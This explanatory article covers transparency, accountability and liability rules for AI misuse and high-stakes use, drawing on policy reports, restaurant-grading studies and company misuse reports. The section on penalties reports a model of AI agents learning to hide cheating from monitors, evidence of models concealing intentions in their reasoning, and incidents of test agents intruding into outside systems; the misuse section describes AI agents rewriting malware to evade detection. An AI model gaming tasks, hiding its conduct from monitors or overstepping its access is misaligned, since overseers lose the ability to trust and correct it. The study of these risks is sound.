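# Transparency and responsibility requirements for AI misuse and high-stakes AI use

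## What do transparency and responsibility requirements ask, and of whom?

Transparency and responsibility requirements for artificial intelligence (AI) oblige people and organisations to disclose information about AI systems or to answer for what happens when someone uses them. Some are laws, while others are contract terms or policies that companies set for themselves. They are meant to limit harm from misuse and from high-stakes deployment. Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm or break the law. High-stakes deployment is use where an error can seriously damage a person's life, health, liberty, income or rights, as in medicine, hiring, public services and war.

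A single system can do both kinds of harm because many current models are general-purpose. The same model can write letters and computer code, answer questions and sort documents. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes criminals using such systems for scams, fraud, blackmail and intimate images made without consent. It also describes useful applications in healthcare. It finds that the crimes are well documented, but that systematic data on how common or severe they are remain limited.

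Suppose a company trains a language model (a system that produces text in response to text) and sells access to it over the internet. A fraudster uses the model to write messages that look as if they came from the recipient's bank. A hospital uses it to read referral letters and rank patients by how urgently a doctor should see them. Both customers use the same software, but the two cases differ in almost every other way, including which rules could work.

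### Disclosure to whom?

A transparency requirement is a duty to give a particular audience specified information about an AI system or its use. The audience may be the public, a regulator, the system's user, or an affected person, meaning someone the system helps make a decision about or someone harmed by its use. Information that one audience needs can be useless to another, or dangerous if it reaches people who would misuse it.

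Regulators, users and the people affected by an AI system need different information about it. A regulator checking whether a developer's filter catches requests for scam messages has to see the filter's rules and how often it fails, but publishing those details would show fraudsters how to word their requests. If a model tends to rank patients over 80 too low when the referral letter is short, the nurse who works from the ranking needs to see that on her screen, in one sentence. An 84-year-old patient in the waiting room needs to know that software helped to place her in the queue, and whom to ask for a second look. A regulator might want all thirty pages of a model's test results, but they wouldn't give the nurse or the patient what they need.

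*Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), written for the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, recommends disclosure in a form that fits the audience, including plain language. It also recommends giving outside researchers access to AI systems, subject to protections for privacy, security and intellectual property.

Those protections can conflict with an affected person's need to know. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, recounts an Associated Press review of a system that US police use to detect gunshots. The company treated the system's workings as a trade secret and shielded its internal records even in court cases, so defence lawyers could not examine the technology behind the evidence. Disclosing the design confidentially to the court and the defence, rather than publishing it, might have served the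 lawyers without helping the company's competitors.

### Accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Mark Bovens, 2007) distinguishes between transparency and accountability, terms people often use interchangeably. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but his definition of accountability applies to AI with little change.

Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, such as an official, a company or a hospital, must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, such as a court, an inspectorate or a professional tribunal. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be formal, like a fine, or informal, like a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose them itself. An audit office, for example, can usually expose waste in a public agency but has to leave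 it to parliament to press for a remedy.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Some think it is enough for the actor to report, justify itself and face a debate. Bovens requires at least the possibility of a sanction, because otherwise the actor only supplies information without commitment. His stricter definition suits AI, where much disclosure has been voluntary. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models. They describe most risk management efforts as still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are starting to turn some practices into law.

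Publishing information meets only part of Bovens's definition of accountability. Suppose the developer in the example puts a model card on its website, a short document describing the model's purpose, the data used to build it and its test results. The developer has provided information and perhaps an explanation, but not to anyone in particular. No one can make it answer follow-up questions, and it need not face consequences if its answers are bad. The card becomes part of an accountability relationship once, for example, a health regulator can read it, demand the test results behind it and stop hospitals from using the model. The regulator still needs the card, or something like it, to know what to ask.

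Publication can have some effect even without all this. Bovens mentions that when school inspectors in the Netherlands and Britain put their reports online, local head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public, although there was little sign that many parents acted on the detailed reports. This effect depends on head teachers caring what people think.

Goodman's report treats accountability as a chain in which disclosures make independent evaluations possible, and the evaluations lead to consequences through liability, regulation or the market. The market link is looser than accountability as Bovens describes it, because a customer who changes supplier can cost the company money without asking it to explain anything.

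Accountability also differs from control in general because it concerns what has already happened. A rule requiring the developer to block scam requests is a form of control. It becomes a matter of accountability when the block fails and the developer has to explain the failure to someone who can act on it.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

"Responsibility" is the least precise of these terms. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, notes in *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* that accountability, responsibility and liability are closely related and carry different meanings across cultures and languages. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the senses of responsibility using a scheme from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Suppose, for example, that the hospital's model ranks a man with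 a heart condition as routine, and he dies before a doctor sees him.

The ranking has causal responsibility for the death if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were enough to bring the death about. The hospital's decision to buy the system and the nurse's failure to notice the mistake quite possibly meet this test too. Since so many things can count as causes, finding one settles very little.

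The nurse's job also includes checking the rankings, an assigned task that Porter and colleagues call role-responsibility. They propose that such a task should be clearly stated, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or bear a penalty. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, people usually seek compensation under negligence law. The man's family would have to show that the hospital owed him a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty.

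A person is morally responsible for a result only if they acted voluntarily and could reasonably have foreseen it. To deserve blame, they must also have fallen short of the care or respect that people owe one another.

Someone can be responsible in one of these senses but not in another. If the hospital gives the nurse four hundred rankings to check in a shift, she has the task, her oversight is among the causes of the death, and her employer or a court may well try to hold her responsible first. But it would be hard to blame her, and much easier to blame whoever set the number at four hundred. The model can also have tasks, but no legal system treats it as a person, and Porter and colleagues hold, with most philosophers, that AI systems are not moral agents. Any inquiry into compensation or blame therefore has to focus on people and organisations.

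The fraudster's responsibility is clear. He caused the loss, intended it, broke the criminal law and deserves the blame, but nobody knows who he is.

### The supply chain

Several companies stand between the computing power behind an AI system and the person who is harmed. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) sorts businesses into three groups: those that supply inputs (data, capital, chips, rented computing), those that design, build and operate AI systems, and those that use the systems in their own work. A company can belong to more than one group.

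For the purposes of misuse and high-stakes deployment, five positions matter:

- The **computing provider** rents out the processors on which models run.
- The **developer** builds the model or system and supplies it. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on the subject, uses the word "provider" for this role.
- The **deployer** uses the system in its own work, as the hospital does.
- The **user** is the person at the keyboard. In the hospital this is the nurse, while the fraudster is deployer and user in one.
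- The **affected person** is the patient, or the target of the scam.

Terminology varies between sources. The OECD uses "deploy" to mean making a system available to others, whereas the EU Act uses "deployer" to mean the organisation that uses the system.

How much a developer can see and do depends on how it supplies the model. Brown contrasts several arrangements. If customers send queries to a model the developer hosts, the developer can monitor use and block prohibited purposes. It knows and controls less if it gives customers the model itself to train further. General-purpose models add a problem of scale, because a developer whose model underlies several hundred products can hardly foresee every use, and a flaw in the model will appear in all of them.

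### The fraudster and the hospital, link by link

Each party knows only part of the scam. The computing provider knows who pays for the processors and how heavily they are used, but usually not what anyone is doing with the model. The developer sees the fraudster's requests and whatever name and payment card he supplied, but not the messages he sends. A request for a convincing bank alert might also come from someone who trains bank staff to spot fakes. The victim sees one message and may never learn that software wrote it.

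The hospital case involves more information and less reason to conceal it. The developer knows how it built and tested the model. The hospital knows its patients and can compare the rankings with what later happened to them. The nurse sees both the ranking and the patient. The patient knows her own symptoms best, but is probably unaware that a model read her letter.

The power to act is distributed differently. As long as the model stays on the developer's service, only the developer can retrain it, refuse a request or close an account. The hospital can stop using the model immediately, or keep it and have a doctor read every letter as well. The nurse can override a ranking if she has time. The computing provider could cut off the developer, but that would stop both the fraud and the hospital's triage. Cutting off access is more useful against a customer who rents processors directly to run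 his own model.

Some of these parties are easier to find afterwards than others. The hospital has an address, managers and records that a regulator can order it to produce. It may be hard to establish who inside the hospital decided what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands, but courts and inspectors can instead hold the organisation as a whole to account. The developer and the computing provider are companies, and they have addresses too. The fraudster gave a false name, may live in another country, and can open a new account when the developer closes the old one.

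He is even harder to catch if the model is open-weight, meaning the developer has published its trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter it. He can then run it on his own machine, where the developer can't see his requests and has no account to close. Misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models, according to *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the International Institute for Sustainable Development's summary of the Bengio assessment.

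This is why requirements against misuse mostly apply to the companies whose services the wrongdoer uses. Fraud is already a crime, and scammers would ignore a further rule to label their messages as machine-written. Lawmakers therefore regulate companies that they can find and that can see some of the activity, such as the developer, the computing provider and, outside the AI supply chain, the bank or telephone company that carries the money or the message. These requirements also burden honest customers, who have to prove who they are and let a company monitor what they type. Requirements for high-stakes deployment can apply directly to the organization using the AI, such as a hospital, as well as to the developer that supplies it.

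The OECD principle ties an actor's duties to its role, the context and its ability to act. The OECD's voluntary due diligence guidance distinguishes companies that cause a harm, contribute to it, or are only directly linked to it through a business relationship. A company that caused or contributed to the harm should help put it right, while one that is only linked to it should use any leverage it has over the others. The developer whose model wrote the scam messages could be in either group, depending on what it knew and what it did about it.

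Even when a company can be identified, it may be hard to hold responsible. Brown points out that a British deployer may depend on a developer outside the jurisdiction of British regulators, and that small deployers often lack the bargaining power to get information or guarantees from a large supplier by contract. People inside the companies may also not see the problem as theirs. Brown cites interviews with 27 AI practitioners who readily acknowledged harms but consistently saw dealing with them as someone else's job, nearly always someone outside their own team.

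### The kinds of duty

Proposals for dealing with AI risk use terms inconsistently. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, extracted 831 measures from 13 frameworks and found that common terms such as "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) referred to different actors and activities. It therefore helps to state who owes each duty and to whom.

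| Duty | Who owes it to whom |
|---|---|
| Documentation | The developer owes deployers and regulators, and sometimes the public, an account of what the system is for, how it performs and where it fails. |
| Identity checks | The computing provider or developer owes the state a check on who its customers are. |
| Content labels | The developer, and whoever publishes AI-made content, owe the audience a sign of where it came from. |
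| Warnings to authorities | The company that runs an AI service owes the police or another authority notice of a user who seems dangerous. |
| Incident reports | The developer or deployer owes a regulator an account of serious harm and, under some schemes, of near misses. |
| Audits | The developer or deployer owes an examiner, preferably an independent one, access to its systems and records. |
| Human oversight | The deployer owes affected persons a competent human being who can question and overrule the system. |
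| Liability | Whoever the law holds liable owes compensation to the person harmed, or a penalty to the state. |

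## Why would disclosure and accountability reduce harm from AI?

Supporters of the duties in the table expect them to reduce harm for four main reasons. Developers know the most about the risks of their systems, so outsiders have to learn about those risks from them. A report of one organisation's failure can stop others from repeating it. The prospect of a penalty can make a precaution worthwhile. And people can contest a decision only if they know about it. Each argument depends on an assumption that sometimes fails.

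### What disclosure has to assume

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, argues that the companies building frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) know the most about what those models can do and what could go wrong. Outsiders see much less. The report cites a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on what they disclose publicly. On average, they scored 31% for disclosing their measures to reduce risk and 15% for disclosing the effects of their models after release.

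The argument depends on the developer having the information and passing it on honestly, but sometimes the developer doesn't have it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI recognised the intruders as its own only after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. Before that announcement, a duty to publish known risks would have revealed nothing about the break-in, though a duty to monitor the agents might have. In high-stakes deployment, the deployer has some of the most useful information, such as what happened to a hospital's patients.

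Sharing reports lets people learn from others' failures. If one hospital reports that an AI model ranks patients over 80 too low when the referral letter is short, other hospitals using it can check for the same fault. Aviation has long collected reports of near misses for this purpose. In computer security, people who find a flaw usually report it privately to the company that makes the software, and publish it only once a fix is available.

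This works only if organisations file the reports and someone passes on the lessons. In medicine, a review from 2000 cited by Hochberg estimated that 50–96% of adverse events went unreported. Reports about misuse, like the details of the scam filter, may have to go to other developers and a regulator but not to the public.

The argument about contesting decisions assumes that an affected person can act on what she learns and that someone has to answer her. Even then, she may not be able to see the fault. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that has a higher error rate for one group but actually harms only one member of it. It is unclear whether the organisation then owes an answer to that person alone or to everyone it exposed to the extra risk. The 84-year-old patient can ask for a review of her place in the queue, but she cannot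 tell from her own case that the model misjudges people her age in general. Finding that out requires the records of thousands of patients, so telling her about the software cannot replace giving a regulator or researcher access to the results.

### Many hands

Even when disclosure reveals what went wrong, everyone involved may still blame someone else. In *Accountability in a computerized society*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (1996) applied the name "many hands" to this problem in computing. Bovens uses the same phrase for large organisations. Cooper and colleagues set out four levels on which software makes the problem worse. No one person in a software company makes all the decisions. Separate groups of engineers write different parts of the program, often on top of code from elsewhere. The finished program depends on other programs, which may be unreliable. It also runs on hardware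 that can fail.

Machine learning involves even more people. Some choose the data, some decide what the model should learn to predict, some train many versions and pick one, and others monitor how it behaves in use. Many developers start from another company's trained model, which many people also helped build. If the hospital's model ranks older patients too low, the cause may be the letters it learned from, someone's definition of "urgent", or how the hospital scans its post. Each company involved could truthfully say that the others contributed.

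Nissenbaum identified three more barriers to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable, blame the computer, or own software while disclaiming liability for it. The claim that bugs are inevitable has become more persuasive since 1996, because statistical models make errors that nobody can predict individually. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a system for detecting skin cancer with an expected accuracy of 94%. The developer can describe almost any missed cancer as one of the expected 6% of errors, even if careless work caused it.

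If the law names a responsible party in advance, no one has to work out who caused what after every accident before holding someone responsible. The law can require the hospital to answer for the rankings it uses, whoever caused the error, and leave the hospital to pursue its supplier. As Cooper and colleagues note, the accountable party may be someone who did not directly cause the harm but has the money to pay for it, the ability to explain it, or a senior position. The choice matters because naming a nurse who can't properly check the four hundred rankings she is given would settle who is responsible without making any patient safer.

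### Trust but verify

In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues argue that developers understand their models best, so the state should draw on their expertise and have them publish information about their safety practices. But developers also profit from the models, so outsiders should be able to check what they say. The report calls this approach "trust but verify" and recommends independent evaluations, legal protection for evaluators and whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harm after a model's release.

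They support the argument with the history of tobacco. Good evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, and the tobacco companies' own research confirmed it. In public, the companies emphasised uncertainty and funded research organisations that called for further study. "Doubt is our product," one executive wrote. The first American warning label, in 1966, was a single line stating that smoking may be hazardous, which the companies had lobbied for in place of a stronger warning. Oil companies behaved similarly. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with 63–83% accuracy, while the company called such projections uncertain.

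Tobacco companies confused people about smoking even though independent studies were already public, so disclosure alone was not enough. Someone with the standing and expertise to contradict published safety claims is also needed. It is harder to establish whether independent checks would have changed the outcome in either industry, and Bommasani and colleagues say only that they could have. They also warn that their success stories, such as seat belts and building codes, involve things that stay within a country's borders, while computing crosses them.

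A second reason to require disclosure is to produce evidence for later rules. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe an evidence dilemma in which AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench the wrong policies, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53, California's law on frontier models, as an attempt to ease this dilemma through disclosure. On this view, a transparency law can be useful before it prevents any accidents, but only if somebody reads the disclosures and lawmakers act on them.

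### When does a penalty make care worthwhile?

The argument about penalties can be written as a condition. Suppose a precaution costs C. If the firm skips it, there is a probability p that a regulator catches the firm and imposes a penalty F. A firm that cares only about money will take the precaution if

p × F > C.

Suppose an additional round of safety testing costs $20 million, and a firm that skips it has a 50% chance of being caught. California's SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation, so the expected penalty is at most $0.5 million, a fortieth of the cost of the tests. Better detection wouldn't help, since even a firm certain to pay the full fine would save $19 million by skipping the tests.

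The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million. If a violation has a 50% chance of drawing that fine, the expected penalty is $300 million, or fifteen times the $20 million cost of the tests. The tests would still be worthwhile if the regulator caught only one violation in twenty-five.

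These numbers are illustrative. Both fines are legal maximums, and a regulator might impose much less. A company that broke California's law repeatedly could owe more than $1 million in total. The formula also assumes that the precaution removes all risk of a penalty. If the tests only reduced that risk from 50% to 40%, they would save the firm only a tenth of F, which is $60 million under the European fine and $100,000 under the Californian one.

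Reputation and liability add to the cost of being careless. Suppose that skipping the tests also creates a 5% chance of an accident for which the firm must pay $500 million in compensation. The expected loss is $25 million, which alone would justify the tests, even in California. Losing customers after a scandal has the same effect. Bommasani and colleagues argue that publishing safety practices and having them checked would strengthen this incentive, because it would be easier to sue careless firms and easier for careful firms to defend themselves.

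Such costs can come very late, though. In 1998 the four largest American tobacco companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, and estimates of their payments over the first 25 years range from $200 billion to $240 billion. Few of the managers who chose to promote doubt in 1954 can still have been in their posts, and a penalty of this size deters only people who expect to be around when it is due. Penalties also do little to deter the fraudster with the false name, because nobody can find him, so p is close to zero and raising F changes very little.

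### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Other fields have had disclosure rules for much longer than AI, and the best-known evidence that such rules can improve health comes from restaurant hygiene grading. In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station used hidden cameras to show filthy restaurant kitchens. Within a month, the county passed an ordinance requiring restaurants to display in their windows the letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection. It took effect in January 1998, although individual cities could decide whether and when to adopt it.

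*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose by about 5% after restaurants were given hygiene grades. Before the grades, a restaurant's revenue didn't respond to its hygiene score, but afterwards a restaurant with an A earned about 5% more than one with a B. The higher scores alone could not show that kitchens were cleaner, because an unusually large number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the threshold for an A. This suggested that inspectors were overlooking occasional violations to help restaurants reach it.

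Jin and Leslie therefore examined hospital admissions from 1995 to 1999. They compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and they compared illnesses that usually come from food with other digestive illnesses. In 1998, food-related admissions fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% elsewhere in the state. Other digestive admissions in Los Angeles rose by 2.9%. Using both comparisons in a statistical model, they estimated that grading cut food-related admissions by 20% where displaying grades was mandatory and by 13% where it was voluntary.

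The result was influential. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) report in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* that nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grading. They had planned to use hospital admissions in a randomised trial of grading near Seattle, but admissions fluctuated too much for them to detect even a 20% effect. So they re-examined Los Angeles using hospital data for 1983–2009 and reports of food-borne illness for 1990–2015.

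The longer record shows that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history hit the south of the state before restaurant grading began. Its main source appears to have been a single egg ranch. Cases peaked around 1994, then fell across the region as egg producers adopted stricter safety measures. In 1998, the first year of grading, the rate of reported salmonella fell by 19.5% in Los Angeles and by 40.8% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades.

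Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test. They applied Jin and Leslie's model to the other counties of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grading in 1998. None had changed its policy in those years, yet they still estimated a drop in food-related admissions of about 24%, close to the 27% they got when they repeated the analysis for Los Angeles. They also found that the model wrongly assumed food-related and other digestive admissions followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. When they corrected this and used Southern California as the comparison, the effect of grading disappeared.

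Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply published under the same title, maintained that the decline held relative to central and northern California. They accepted that it was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, thought this unlikely. Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and the supposed effect appeared across the region in the first quarter of 1998, when inspectors could have graded only some of Los Angeles County's 20,000 restaurants.

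The outbreak seems to me the better explanation on this evidence.

Grading may still prevent illness. In an earlier version of the re-analysis, Ho and colleagues noted that the improved methods lack the statistical power to detect even substantial effects. They also did not challenge the findings on inspection scores and revenue. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study carried out with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that showing hygiene scores on Yelp cut purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to the others, which supports the idea that diners respond to disclosure. The evidence that grades change behaviour is therefore better than the evidence that they prevent illness.

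Restaurant grading is also an easier case than most AI disclosure. Diners see a single letter when choosing where to eat and can walk to the next restaurant, and the county was already inspecting every kitchen. A patient in a waiting room can't easily switch to a hospital with a different ranking model, and often no inspector has tested the model in use.

### Can penalties teach concealment?

A penalty for detected failures rewards both avoiding failure and avoiding detection. Hochberg models this problem in reinforcement learning, where an AI system tries different actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. Developers can penalise the system in training whenever a monitor detects it cheating on its tasks. Hochberg asks whether the system then stops cheating or learns to hide it.

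In the model, an AI agent faces some tasks that it can solve and some that nobody can. It can work honestly, cheat openly, hide its cheating, or report that the task is impossible. In an invented example, success earns 1 point, honest effort subtracts 0.2 points, cheating subtracts 0.05, and hiding the cheating subtracts another 0.05. The monitor catches 90% of open cheating but only 20% of hidden cheating, and an agent that is caught loses the reward for success.

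| Action | Average payoff without penalty | Average payoff with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work on a solvable task | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Honest work on an impossible task | 0 | 0 |
| Open cheating | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Hidden cheating | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Without a penalty, the agent's best strategy is to cheat openly on every task. The penalty works on tasks the agent knows it can solve, because honest work becomes the best strategy there. On impossible tasks, the best strategy becomes cheating and hiding it. The monitor then raises fewer alarms, and the developer may conclude that the cheating has stopped.

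Hochberg's general condition is that hiding beats open cheating whenever the loss from hiding is smaller than the penalty it avoids. In the example, that loss is 0.05, and hiding reduces the chance of losing the reward by 0.7. To make hidden cheating worthless on impossible tasks, the monitor would have to catch more than 90% of it. A fine on top of the lost reward could also work, but it would have to exceed 3.5 times the reward, assuming no false alarms. The developer can't calculate this figure from the monitor's alarms, because cheating that the monitor misses doesn't trigger one.

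The experimental evidence is mixed. Hochberg cites a study in which a model lost reward whenever a second model caught it cheating. The model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intentions in its written reasoning. He also re-analysed 266 published training runs in which developers had penalised language models when a detector found signs of deception. The models wrote code that had to pass a visible test, while further tests stayed hidden. Of the 119 runs with low detector scores, 75 had a pass rate at least 10 percentage points lower once the hidden tests were counted, so a low score was weak evidence of good work. But gaps of more than 30 points were less common with the heaviest penalty (13 of 90 runs) than with the lightest (46 of 86). The re-analysis therefore does not support the claim that penalties increased concealment. Nobody has tested the theoretical model's exact conditions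 on real language models.

Hochberg proposes two changes to training. Developers should repair the test or environment that rewarded the cheating, so that it rewards neither open nor hidden cheating. They should also reward an agent for honestly reporting that a task is impossible, and check a sample of these reports to discourage false ones. In some of his simulations, the agent learned to report only if the reward for reporting came before the penalty.

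His model is about AI systems, but a company can face a similar choice after an accident. Suppose the fine is $600 million and the regulator has a 50% chance of discovering an accident that the company doesn't report. Reporting it costs $600 million for certain, while silence costs $300 million on average. The large fine that made safety testing worthwhile also gives the company a reason to hide the accident. The law can change this by cutting the fine to below $300 million for companies that report accidents, or by adding a penalty of more than $600 million for companies caught hiding them. Companies do sometimes keep quiet. When journalists revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over an obscure German wiki forum, the company's leadership had reportedly known for weeks, according to Hochberg.

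Hochberg therefore wants developers to report incidents and near misses to an independent body, along with the fix they applied. They would state whether the fix penalised the failure or removed its cause, and whether a monitor that played no part in training had confirmed the result. They would leave out details that a model could use to evade the monitors. Hochberg knows of no body with both the access and the mandate to receive such reports from every developer, so the proposal would probably need new regulation or wider powers for an existing regulator.

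## How are malicious users of AI identified, and what is disclosed about them?

A penalty can deter fraudsters only if someone can find them, and the search usually starts with the company that hosts the AI model they use. That company sees their requests but not their victims, so it has to recognise a crime from the activity on its own servers.

### From a request to a ban

Customers accept an AI company's usage policy when they open an account, which lets the company close the account without waiting for a court to establish a crime. Software screens the traffic because no staff could read millions of conversations. Some programs block forbidden requests on arrival, and others flag accounts for human investigators. The investigators compare what the customer did with what they know about criminal groups and decide whether to ban the account. They may also pass their findings to the authorities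 or to other companies.

Human review of flagged accounts matters because malicious customers are rare. Suppose 100 of a company's million accounts are malicious, and its software flags 95% of those and 1% of the honest ones. The software will flag 95 malicious accounts and 9,999 honest ones. If the company banned every flagged account, about 99% of the banned accounts would be honest.

Even a careful reader may be unable to tell what a customer intends. For example, an intruder can use a program that exploits a known software flaw, but a security team needs the same program to check that its repair works.

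A ban also removes an account rather than a person, and the account may not belong to the attacker. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes criminals who stole other organisations' API keys, the codes that let a program use a paid account. They used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack further organisations. Tracing the requests made with that key to the account holder would have identified a victim of the theft rather than the attackers.

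### What the companies publish

Anthropic published that report in September 2026. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (here, copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers without permission). Those responsible included suspected state groups, ordinary criminals, spyware vendors and propaganda institutions.

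In one case, a group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group used AI at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product detected the group's malicious software, AI agents rewrote it until the product no longer detected it. Human operators stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions.

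Apart from one distillation case, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable and Mythos models, which include its most capable ones. The stronger safeguards on those models may have worked, few attackers may have had access to them, or Anthropic may have missed the attackers who did.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, covers misuse of Google's Gemini models and of other companies' tools. It describes attackers moving from basic prompts to systems in which several AI agents work together with little human direction. Anthropic reports the same shift. Their agreement is stronger evidence than either report alone because the two companies see different customers, although both have an interest in showing that their models are powerful and their investigators capable.

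Case reports like these don't show how common each type of misuse is. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard public catalogue of attack techniques. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

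Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. In 69% of them, the user sought help developing tools, nearly always malicious software. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one compromised machine to others in the same network.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding up points for the threat the person posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible damage. Traditional risk formulas multiply their parts, but adding them means a case can still score above zero when one part is zero, as with working malware that has no known victim. The score therefore measures concern and doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed. The average score was 46.8 across all accounts and 56.4 among those that used lateral movement.

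Technical skill and the number of techniques used, the usual signs of a dangerous attacker, correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28 and r = 0.27). An espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 received the maximum score of 100 and used 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. The campaign stood out because its operators set up an AI agent to carry out many stages of the attack in sequence. Each stage might look ordinary on its own, so an investigator has to follow the whole sequence.

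### What the reports can and cannot show

In the study, the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are doing more dangerous things with AI, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

Better detection could in principle explain the entire rise in the higher-risk share from 33% to 56%. Suppose that 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk attackers were active in each half of the year, and that Anthropic caught 40% of the low-risk group in both halves. If it caught 20% of the higher-risk group in the first half, its sample would contain 400 low-risk and 200 higher-risk accounts, so 33% would be higher-risk. If better detection raised that 20% to 51% in the second half, the sample would contain 400 low-risk and 510 higher-risk accounts, and the higher-risk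 share would be 56% even though the attackers had not changed.

These numbers are invented, and the real change probably came from both a shift in behaviour and better detection. Guru and colleagues point out that the techniques that became more common are ones people use after breaking into a network. That fits a shift in behaviour, but better detection of serious intrusions would produce the same pattern.

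The published cases are also not a representative sample. The 832 accounts are a subset of those Anthropic banned for cyber misuse, and Guru and colleagues chose them because the company had enough detail to classify their techniques. The September report is even more selective, since Anthropic describes its cases as the "most notable and novel" it found, not as typical misuse. Neither collection can show how common misuse is or whether the number of attackers is growing. If next year's report contained fewer cases of fraud, readers couldn't tell whether fraud had fallen or fraudsters had become better at hiding.

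Outsiders also can check little about the cases. The National (2026) quoted a user of the social network X who complained that Anthropic's claims "cannot be verified", which is mostly right. In July 2026, Microsoft's security researchers had published their own account of one method in the Russian case, an attack on people using hotel Wi-Fi. Their account supports Anthropic's description of the attack, but only Anthropic has the conversations that would show how much Claude contributed.

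An independent examiner could fill some of these gaps by reading a random sample of accounts that the company had not flagged. If 2 accounts in a sample of 1,000 turned out to be malicious, a company with a million unflagged accounts would have missed roughly 2,000, with a wide margin of error. However, a stranger would also have read the conversations of 998 honest people. Examining a random sample of bans would intrude on fewer people and show how often the company bans customers by mistake.

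Defenders gain most from published reports that include technical traces, such as the addresses and files an attacker used, because they can search their own networks for them. But attackers can read the same reports and learn what to replace. The Russian group's agents could rebuild detected tools automatically, so such traces may be out of date soon after publication. Anthropic also shares technical information privately with governments and other companies, which makes more sense for details that lose their value once the attacker sees them.

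A description of an attacker's general method goes out of date more slowly. It may give some readers ideas, but capable criminals already have similar tools, and Anthropic notes that anyone can download software for building attack agents. Screening details need the most protection. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the total numbers of bans, successful appeals and referrals to the authorities, so there is little security reason to withhold them.

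### Checking who rents the computers

"Know your customer" rules require banks to verify who their customers are before serving them. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, distinguishes two ways to apply the idea to AI: computing providers could check the developers who rent their chips, and AI companies could check their users.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) set out the first version of this scheme for the United States. The scheme was meant to let the government know who was building the most capable models, and to close a gap in US export controls, which stopped Chinese organisations from buying advanced AI chips but not from renting them over the internet.

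In their scheme, the duty to check a customer depends on how much computing the customer uses. Providers already charge by the chip-hour, and can estimate the total from that:

operations = number of chips × seconds × operations per second for each chip × share of capacity in use

For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, running for 1,000 hours at 40% of capacity, perform about 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The provider can calculate this total without looking at the customer's data or model. Above a threshold the government sets, the provider would have to verify the customer's identity, keep records, look for signs of fraud, and report customers who match a high-risk profile. The government could then order the provider to cut off a customer.

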